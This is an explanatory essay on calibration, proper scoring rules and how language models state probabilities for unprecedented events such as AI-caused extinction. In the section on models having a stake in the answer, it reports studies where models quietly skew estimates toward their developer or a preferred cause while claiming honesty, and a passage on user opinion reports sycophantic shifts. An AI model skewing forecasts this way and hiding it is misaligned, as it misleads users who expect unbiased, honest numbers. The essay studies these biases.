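# How a language model should state probabilities about unprecedented future events

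## What is a calibrated probability, and what is missing for an unprecedented event?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. Meteorologists publish these forecasts every day, and people now also ask for them from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the questions are about ordinary events, such as an election or next month's inflation figure. For these, a forecaster can choose a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and look up the *base rate*, which is how often the event happened in that class. Other questions are about an *unprecedented event*, one with no past case similar enough to supply an agreed base rate. An example is "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century?"

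Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a closely related question and got a median answer of 10%. It is not obvious what would make that 10% right or wrong. We have a well-developed account of what makes a rain forecast right or wrong, and most of the trouble with extinction arises because parts of that account don't apply to it.

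### How a language model comes to state a probability

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process produces an answer of "10%" in the same way as any other text.

This means that two different numbers are in play. The *verbalised probability* is the 10% that the user reads. The *token probabilities* stay inside the system, though a researcher with access can pose the question as yes-or-no and look up how much probability the model puts on "Yes" as the next token. Nothing in the mechanism forces the two to agree. (There is even a third number, the probability of writing "10" where the model might have written "5". It tells you how steady the answer will be over repeated runs,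 and nothing directly about extinction.)

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to explain why a model's token probabilities should differ from the probability of an event. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If the model is continuing ordinary prose about coin tosses, its token probabilities will follow how often people write "heads". Writing habits are a poor guide to the world. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow. If the model instead has to guess the outcome and gets credit for correct guesses, it should always answer "heads", so the token probability of "heads" should be close to 1. That strategy is right 70% of the time, whereas guessing heads on 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time. The correct output is 0.7 only when the prompt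 asks for the probability itself.

The same reasoning applies to extinction. A model tuned to give the most likely answer should put nearly all its token probability on "No", whether it would write 1% or 40% when asked for a number. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking for the number directly, though they acknowledge that these numbers are often poorly calibrated.

The gap is easy to produce in experiments. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked it to draw one outcome. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. Yet for five common families of distributions, the same model correctly named the distribution's type and parameters at least 90% of the time. Larger untrained models sampled no better. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*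 (2026) cites a similar case in which Llama-2-13B-chat, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, puts over 60% of its probability on "5".

Token probabilities also shift with the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took five open models' answers to factual questions and measured the token probability of the same answers after two different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt changed whether token or verbalised probabilities were better calibrated. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared the two on real forecasting questions and found that neither was clearly better, though it used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller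 than the leading ones.

For extinction, the choice between token probabilities and the probabilities a model writes is fairly simple, because chatbot users never see token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that people who use language models in general rely on what the model writes and how it hedges, and that good calibration in the token probabilities does not guarantee good calibration in the written answer.

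### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they give a 30% probability occur in the long run. The table shows three invented forecasters who answer the same 100 questions, 20 of which turn out to be "yes".

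| Forecaster | Stated probability | Number of questions | Ended in "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 5% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| | 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| | 65% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Base-rate | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Overconfident | 1% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| | 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| | 90% | 20 | 13 | 65% |

The discerning forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and three of the sixty questions that received 5% ended in "yes". We can't tell from any one of those three whether its 5% was a mistake, because if 5% was right for all sixty, about three would still end in "yes". A single event either happens or doesn't, so its "frequency" is 0% or 100%, and every forecast in between differs from it. *The calibration question* (1984), a paper in the philosophy of science, accordingly treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, not of an opinion about a particular event.

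Saying that a model's 10% for extinction is well calibrated doesn't mean anything yet, because calibration describes how the model uses "10%" across many questions. Anyone who cites the model's record on other questions to support its extinction forecast must also argue that the extinction question belongs in the same group as those questions, and the record alone can't establish that.

The base-rate forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but useless to anyone who wants to know which 20 events to prepare for. Dawid makes the same point about a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, and describe the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. For an unprecedented event,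 a forecaster cannot even fall back on the base rate, because there is no agreed one.

The overconfident forecaster sorts the questions just as well as the discerning one but states probabilities that are too extreme. A common summary of such errors is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated probability and observed share, weighted by the number of questions. Here it is 9.4 percentage points.

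A theorem by Dawid suggests that forecasters can't detect their own miscalibration by examining their confidence before the outcomes are known. It shows that a forecaster who issues a series of forecasts, learns the outcomes along the way, and always obeys the laws of probability must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. Dawid saw this as an embarrassment for Bayesian theory, because no realistic forecaster should be so sure. Every forecaster who meets these conditions has this confidence, so it is not evidence of good calibration.

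### Two scores, and why honesty pays

Calibration tables need many forecasts, but a *scoring rule* assigns a number to each forecast separately once the question *resolves*, meaning its outcome becomes known. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the *Brier score* is (p − y)². The *logarithmic score* is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Both are written here so that lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and the logarithmic score back at least to Good in 1952.

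Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) uses as the baseline a language model has to beat. In the table above, the discerning forecaster averages 0.106, the overconfident one 0.121 and the base-rate one 0.160. The overconfident forecaster beats the base-rate one, even though the base-rate one is perfectly calibrated, because the Brier score rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as getting the percentages right.

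Both scores are *proper*: a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the true probability of the event. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p², so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the stated probability p. The other term is a square, so it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Stating any number other than q therefore raises the expected loss. Philosophers dispute whether a one-off event has a true probability, but the proof does not require one. If q is the forecaster's *credence*, or degree of belief, the same algebra shows that stating this credence minimises the loss the forecaster expects.

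Scoring by the absolute distance between p and y instead of the squared distance is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. The expected loss becomes q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). For any q below one half, this is smallest at p = 0, so a forecaster with a credence of 10% in extinction would minimize their expected loss by announcing 0%.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it treats small probabilities very differently. Suppose the true probability is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The Brier score adds an expected penalty of 0.009², or 0.000081, the same as for saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error almost ninety times as much as the second. If a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, the logarithmic loss is infinite, while the Brier loss is 1. This difference matters a good deal for catastrophes, where much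 of the argument is over whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

Language models are pretrained with the logarithmic score. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why models with no further training are well calibrated on factual questions. If a model were 70% confident on questions that it got right only 60% of the time, lowering its probability for those answers would reduce its loss, and training usually makes such easy improvements. To measure confidence, the researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which most chatbots have had, and when models reasoned step by step before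 answering, as many chatbots do.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so on extinction it rewards the model for predicting what people write, which may not closely track the actual chance. Developers can instead score a model's forecasts against real outcomes and use the score as a training reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, but it works only where outcomes are available.

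### What a single "no" is worth

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 10% that some catastrophe will happen within a fixed period, and it doesn't happen. The first gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second gets 0.01, so the first forecast looks a hundred times better.

The outcome is almost worthless as evidence of which forecaster had the better number. The first forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, so the outcome favours the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who began with no preference between the two should now think the odds are 11 to 10 that the first had the better number. Propriety guarantees that honest reporting is the best policy in expectation, but it doesn't determine how quickly the scores will separate a good forecaster from a bad one.

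More questions help, but slowly. If the two forecasters give 1% and 10% on a series of independent questions and every answer is "no", each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster by 1.1. The odds pass 20 to 1 on the 32nd question, when they rise from about 19 to about 21. The 10% forecaster could still be right, since a run of 32 noes would then have about a 3% chance. A single "yes" favours the 10% forecaster by 10 to 1, so after 31 noes and one "yes" the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster are only about 1.9 to 1.

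A forecaster can collect 32 independent questions about the weather in a few months, but nobody has that many about the end of humanity. There is only one century to observe, and the obvious substitutes (extinction by 2050, by 2075, by 2100) overlap so heavily that their outcomes provide little more evidence than a single question would.

### Four kinds of question

How much of this machinery is available depends on the question. Four kinds are worth separating.

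| Kind of question | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves soon | Will US consumer prices be at least 4% higher than a year earlier in next month's report? | Nothing: scores, calibration tables and feedback all work |
| Resolves in decades | Will there be a permanently inhabited base on Mars in 2070? | Scores and feedback while the forecast is still of use; a long record of similar outcomes |
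| Too vague ever to resolve | Will AI turn out well for humanity? | An agreed outcome, and so any score at all |
| "Yes" leaves nobody to score it | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | A score for "yes", and with it the guarantee that honesty pays |

Nearly everything we know about how accurately language models forecast comes from questions that resolve soon. Lu's questions resolved after 38 days on average, and those of Turtel and colleagues had horizons of 7 to 90 days. Turtel and colleagues also exclude any question that cannot be settled unambiguously, and Yuan and colleagues discard those that the forecasting site Metaculus marks as ambiguous. Removing vague questions is sensible when building a test, but the results then don't show how well models forecast them.

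A question that resolves in decades is still well defined, and an institution that waited for the outcome could score the forecast. But by then the model that made it will be long out of service, and anyone who acted on the forecast will have done so without knowing how good it was.

Better wording can remove some of the vagueness. Kauk used a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no end date. Without a date, the answer can never be settled as "no", however long humans survive. Reasonable people could also disagree for a long time about whether some future arrangement between humans and machines counts as disempowerment. Adding "this century" and dropping disempowerment fixes both problems, although the word "causes" leaves some room for argument, for example over a pathogen that a person designed with an AI system's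 help.

Better wording can't fix the question in the last row, because if the answer is "yes", no one is left to record the outcome. A forecast can be scored only if the answer is "no", and its Brier loss is then p², where p is the stated probability. If we count the loss as zero when nobody computes one, the expected loss is (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever the true risk q is. The logarithmic score fails in the same way, since its loss after a "no" is also smallest at p = 0. If a committee met in 2101 to rank today's models by their scores on this question, a model that had answered 0% would come first, even if the risk had been one in two.

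## What do language models answer now, and what moves their answers?

When language models must give a probability for the end of humanity, they rarely answer 0%. Kauk's median across 241 models from 33 developers, all queried on 6 November 2026, was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%.

Kauk's question came word for word from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large poll of AI researchers. It has no deadline and counts disempowerment as well as extinction, so a coherent forecaster's answer to it must be at least as high as its answer to "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century?", and possibly much higher.

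Each model had to give a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a justification of at most 150 words. Kauk ran every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, from no reasoning to maximum effort. The models had no web access and no system prompt (the instructions that a developer normally places before a conversation). The headline figures are averages over each model's runs at its default setting.

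Because 1,321 researchers had answered the same question, the two groups can be set side by side.

| | 241 language models, 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' typical answer is twice the median researcher's and well below the researchers' mean. The bigger difference is that the models' answers vary less than the experts' do. Someone who gets about 10% from each of four chatbots could easily conclude, wrongly, that the experts have settled on 10%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people selected for their record of accurate forecasts) and domain experts differed by roughly a factor of ten.

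Human answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a lightly adapted version of the same question, from people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. The researchers in the table answered three years before the models did, so some of the gap may come from changes in AI over that period.

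### What goes with a higher or lower number

More expensive models give higher risk estimates. After adjusting for release date, reasoning level and other features, Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough proxy for capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but the pattern has several possible explanations.

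Release date made no clear difference to the estimates, but those from newer models varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than models from American developers.

Longer reasoning barely moved the estimate but widened the interval, mostly upwards. The upper bound was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort. In 88% of answers at default settings, models chose loss of control over AI as the cause, ahead of competitive pressure, organisational failure and malicious use.

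Answers also vary by chance. Kauk reports an intraclass correlation of 0.54 for single runs, which means that differences between models and settings account for only 54% of the variance in individual answers. The other 46% is variation between runs of the same model at the same setting. Combined with the spread in the table, this implies that repeated answers from one model have a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points. A user who gets 7% from one chatbot and 12% from another may be seeing only this random variation. Averaging five runs raises the correlation to 0.85, so the study's averages are much steadier than the single answers a user sees.

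### What a single prompt leaves open

Kauk's prompt required the models to respond only in a fixed machine-readable format, with a slot for a number between 0 and 1 and no way to decline. Of 3,330 calls, 70 failed for technical reasons and only 40 others returned no usable answer. So nearly every model will give a number when instructed to. These results don't show what models volunteer in ordinary conversation, where the same model might quote a survey, give a range, ask what the user means by "disempowerment" or refuse.

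The prompt also described four routes to catastrophe in some detail, with examples such as engineered pathogens and deceptive AI systems. Without these descriptions, the models might have given a different number. Kauk used one English wording and one interface, and acknowledges both as limitations. He suggests varying the wording, language and context to test how stable the answers are.

### Why 241 models are worth about one opinion

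The 241 similar answers would be strong evidence for 10% only if the models' errors were independent. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors, but it doesn't remove errors that the models share.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose each of n estimates has an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

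m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

which Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit to the statistician Leslie Kish. With 241 models and an assumed correlation of 0.8, m is 241/193, or about 1.25. More models would hardly help, since m can never exceed 1/r, which is also 1.25 here.

The 0.8 correlation has to be an assumption for this question because nobody knows the models' errors. We can't infer it from Kauk's narrow spread either, since models would agree closely whether they shared a mistake or were all right. To estimate the correlation, we need questions with known answers.

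Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which stayed almost the same when Spiro dropped the questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

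I would not take the 0.77 entirely at face value, though.

 

Spiro measures each error against the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If two perfect forecasters both gave an event a 30% chance, their errors would be identical whether or not it happened. Across many such events, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even though neither forecaster had made a mistake. Part of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from chance in the outcomes, which affects both forecasters' errors.

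Fortuna and Bertalanič avoid this problem by using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of fixed quantities. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models, all far smaller than the leading ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families, so counting developers instead of models wouldn't solve the panel's problem of correlated errors.

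| Correlation of errors | Where the figure comes from | What 241 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Middle of the range Spiro cites for human forecasters | 4.9 |
| 0.59 | Different models, Fermi questions (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | Three models, resolved forecasts (Spiro) | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | Assumed for the extinction question | 1.25 |
| 0.91 | One model asked repeatedly (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 1.1 |

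The exact value matters little. Any correlation above one half leaves the whole panel worth fewer than two independent opinions.

Newer models show the same redundancy. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions, using a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, because its forecasts differed more from the others. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the remaining forecasts could make up for the loss.

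Models can agree more without becoming more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let their models debate, three rounds reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but did not change the shared error. The narrowing spread among Kauk's newer models could likewise be convergence that leaves accuracy unchanged.

The most likely shared source for the models' answers on extinction is their training text, which includes published surveys on the question. Kauk searched the models' explanations for words such as "survey", "expert" and "forecaster" and found that 18% contained at least one. More of the answers could rely on human estimates, because a model can learn a figure without citing it. Kauk concludes that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgment. Anyone who treats the researchers' survey and the models' answers as separate evidence is probably counting some of the same evidence twice.

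The discount for correlated errors applies to people too. If the researchers' errors had a correlation of 0.2, all 1,321 researchers would count as about five independent opinions. But their answers at least show their disagreement.

### Could a model know something that the surveys don't?

Kauk raises a reply to all this. Language models can, to some degree, predict which questions they will answer correctly and describe habits they picked up in training. On simple tasks, a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. If this self-knowledge grows with capability, a strong model's estimate might be based partly on what AI systems can do. The higher numbers from expensive models would then be a sign of that self-knowledge.

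The price pattern fits that explanation, but an expensive model may instead retain more of the literature on AI risk, or its developer may have trained it differently. The reasoning results also give the reply little support. A model with relevant self-knowledge should be able to use it when given time to reason, yet longer reasoning left the estimate almost unchanged. Self-knowledge could also contribute only so much, because a model might have exact information about its own coding ability but little about its successors, or about how governments and companies will handle them.

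Kauk proposes two tests. Researchers could check whether stated risks follow measured capabilities instead of price. They could also train a model on text with the published estimates removed and see whether its answer is still near 10%. The second test would be more informative. A large change in the answer would be good evidence that models had been repeating the published estimates. If the answer stayed near 10%, those estimates would no longer explain it, although the training text would still include everything else people write about AI, including the arguments behind the estimates.

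### When the model has a stake in the answer

Training can also give a model preferences that can bias its forecasts. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model's preferences influence an answer that the user expects to be unbiased. "Preference" here means a pattern in what the model states or does, and implies nothing about an inner life.

Their method needs no correct answer, so it is useful for questions like extinction. They write several versions of a prompt, differing only in a detail that should be irrelevant, and compare many answers to each. In one task, the model estimates the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it is below, or the reverse. The threshold is the model's own median answer when no donation is mentioned, so an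 unbiased model's estimates should favor the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6's about 58%.

When the threshold was 40 million and an estimate below it favored the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 began its reasoning at 54 million spots, moved down to 48 million and then 41 million, and stopped at 36 million, all while writing that it was giving an honest estimate.

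Two other tasks are closer to the forecasts people ask for. In *AI Bubble*, a user who is thinking of investing in a named AI company asks for the probability that the AI bubble will pop within five years. A lower number is better for the company. In *AGI Tweet*, the user quotes a post in which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, tags an AI company in passing. The user then asks for the probability that any company will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) through language models by about 2035. Here a higher number is better for the company.

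Betley and colleagues wrote each question in three wordings, put each of six company names into each wording, and drew 1,000 answers for every combination. The table shows how much the average probability changed when the prompt named the model's own developer instead of one of the other five companies.

| Model | *AI Bubble*: chance that the bubble pops | *AGI Tweet*: chance of AGI through language models |
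|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 points | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

On average, the Claude models favoured Anthropic, the GPT models showed no consistent lean, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The results varied a good deal between wordings. Gemini's shift on *AGI Tweet* was −9.7 points with one wording and +0.4 with another.

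The company is arguably relevant in *AI Bubble* if the model takes the user to be asking whether that particular investment is wise, as it does in some reasoning traces. That argument is much weaker for *AGI Tweet*, where the company appears only as a tag and the question covers AGI from any lab.

Users would rarely learn of the bias from the answer. On *AI Bubble*, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but seldom said whether it had changed the number. On *AGI Tweet*, most answers didn't mention one. Betley and colleagues had another model classify the answers. At most 1.7% of any model's answers on either task gave the impression that the relationship had skewed the estimate, and at most 3.2% of its reasoning traces did.

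These results can't be used to rank the developers. Betley and colleagues built the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude models, so they were more likely to find Claude's weak spots. A GPT model may also show less bias because its preference for OpenAI is weaker, not because it keeps its preferences out of its answers. All of these models also ran without a system prompt. When Betley and colleagues added the one Anthropic publishes for its Claude chatbot, the bias in the donation task fell by more than half for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

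Shifts of two to six points would matter a lot if they carried over to an extinction estimate of 10%, but they may not. A harder problem is that comparing prompts reveals only preferences whose influence changes with the prompt. If training had biased a model against predicting disaster, or toward sounding concerned about it, that bias would affect every version of the extinction question equally, and comparing the answers would not reveal it.

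A general bias towards AI might affect models' answers. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%. It is hard to say which way such a bias would push an estimate of extinction risk, because a model that overrates AI's importance might overrate its dangers as well as its benefits.

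### The user's opinion and the user's words

People who ask about extinction often reveal what they think. A stated opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily flattering the user. To separate flattery from a response to evidence, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts: one with no opinion, one in which a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and one in which the user believes it. The last two contain the same opinion, so any extra movement when the user holds it looks like sycophancy. The tasks included forecasting how a conversation would end and making judgments about morality and cultural norms.

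Most of the models moved further when the user held a belief than when a third person did. The total shift, which Atwell and colleagues measure in log-odds, varied widely between models. If the average shifts carried over, a user's stated belief in catastrophe would move Claude Haiku 4.5 from 10% to about 11.5%, GPT-4o mini from 10% to about 14%, and Llama 3.2 1B from 10% to about 26%. These are small or older models, and the leading ones may behave differently. But a typical user's hunch about extinction carries almost no information, so even the smallest of these shifts would be hard to justify.

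Models' answers also depend on which outcome the question names. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%, but they added up to more than that for 14 of the 16 models, and to about 110% on average for GPT-5.4. The sums for the other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, were about 95% and 92%.

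Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimism, but that name seems wrong. An optimistic model that gave success 80% and failure 20% would score as neutral. A sum above 100% means that the model gives an outcome, whether success or failure, a higher probability when asked about it than when asked about its opposite. This is closer to a habit of saying yes, and it resembles the overestimates of "yes" that Spiro found.

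This suggests asking a model about human survival as well as extinction. A model with the same habit would give a higher risk of extinction when asked about it directly than its answer about survival would imply. However, Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios with reasonable probabilities between 20% and 80%, and the effect could be quite different near 1% or 10%. The discrepancy disappeared when they stated the base rate in the prompt, but an unprecedented event has no agreed base rate to state.

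Uninformative wording can affect a model's forecast more than relevant information does. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, built artificial company announcements and varied the tone of the commentary separately from the earnings. In five of six models, tone moved the forecast more than whether earnings had beaten expectations did. The largest of these models had under 8 billion parameters, and Khaybullina measured token probabilities, so the result applies more to small models than to the chatbots most people use.

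Language models' estimates also shift toward irrelevant numbers, an effect known as *anchoring*. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments that found it in several generations of GPT models. Betley and colleagues found it in a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which tended to give higher estimates when the threshold in the donation bet was higher. A user who writes "I've read that it's 50%, what do you think?" gives the model both an anchor and an opinion.

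### Timelines for transformative AI

Questions about when a transformative technology will arrive raise the same difficulties, and the technology also has to be defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides a useful human benchmark from a survey in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

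The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The condition is easy to lose. A chatbot that tells a user "experts expect AGI by 2050" has dropped the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds falls somewhere between the last two. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

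*AGI Tweet* comes closest to giving a model's answer among the experiments above, but its probabilities aren't directly comparable with the panel's because its question uses an earlier date, counts only AGI reached through language models and doesn't define AGI. The size of the shift can still be compared with the panel's estimate. Tagging Anthropic in somebody else's post raised Claude Opus 4.7's estimate by 3.2 points, while the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

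Human forecasts on this subject also go out of date quickly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' most common expectation for AI's impact by 2040 moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". A model that answers without searching the web can draw only on the forecasts in its training text, and the user can't easily tell how old those are.

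## Can an event without precedent have a probability?

Nearly every language model will state a probability that humanity will end if the prompt requires one. Whether that number can be correct, or even meaningful, depends on what a probability is, which philosophers and statisticians have disagreed about for more than a century.

### Every event belongs to many classes

On the frequency view, a probability is the share of similar cases in which something happens. A single event has no frequency of its own, so Hans Reichenbach, who defended a version of this view, held that "we must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference class". The frequency in that class then serves as the event's probability.

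Reichenbach also saw the difficulty that every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) discusses the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with the same gene mutation. Doctors who also considered her age or her relatives' health might have reached a different figure, and neither figure would be more truly her risk than the other.

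Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That works fairly well for cancer, but for extinction caused by AI, the classes with plenty of cases are too broad. No technology that humans have invented has wiped them out, which suggests a probability of zero. Over 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, though that took hundreds of millions of years.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rivals to the frequency view share its reference class problem, because they also give an event different probabilities depending on how someone describes it. If probability is a matter of counting equally possible cases, the answer depends on how you divide up the cases. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, you must decide which features define the set-up. A view that allows any consistent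 set of beliefs avoids the problem, but it doesn't explain why anyone should use those probabilities as a guide.

Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on some description of the case. "What is the chance of extinction?" is then an incomplete question, though knowing this doesn't tell you which description to use. Höltgen adds that even a full description doesn't determine the probability, since two mortality tables can give different probabilities for the same kind of patient. Höltgen treats every probability as the output of a method that predicts from selected features of a situation. This seems right to me for language models, whose answers on extinction depend on their training and the prompt.

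### Credences, bets and things nobody can measure

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s treated a probability as a credence, or degree of belief, measured by the bets a person is willing to make. If your credence in some event is 10%, you regard 10 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it happens. You can set that price without a reference class, so an unprecedented event can have a probability as easily as a coin toss can.

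Ramsey soon moved away from treating credence as a psychological quantity. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

In 1921, the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that people can always put a number on a probability. Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Keynes thought that probability was a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that many of these relations had no numerical value. He observed that underwriters consider a risk properly insurable when its probability lies within narrow limits, or when they can balance their bets to cover every outcome; extinction meets neither condition.

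Keynes later gave the prospect of a European war as an example of something with no calculable probability. He seems to have misclassified war, since forecasters now routinely put numbers on wars and the better ones have good records over short horizons. Höltgen reads Knight's kind of uncertainty as the absence of a prediction method that people trust, so a subject can leave the category once people trust a method for predicting it. Extinction is still uncertain in this sense, although the weather no longer is.

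### What the Dutch book argument proves

The *Dutch book* argument is the standard reason for thinking that some sets of credences are worse than others, even if credences needn't match any frequency. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to the person who accepts them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone with a credence of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

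Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the reasoning in four premises:

1. Your credences match your betting prices.
2. If your betting prices break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses you money whatever happens.
3. If there is such a set of bets, you are open to a sure loss.
4. If you are open to a sure loss of this kind, you are irrational.

It follows that credences that break the laws of probability are irrational.

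Prices that violate the laws of probability provably permit a Dutch book. One of these laws is that, if A and B are incompatible events, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose you price a bet on A at a, a bet on B at b, and a bet on "A or B" at r, where r is more than a + b. An opponent sells you the bet on "A or B" and buys the other two from you. You lose r − (a + b) whatever happens, because anything you win on one side you pay out on the other. If r is less than a + b, the opponent reverses every trade.

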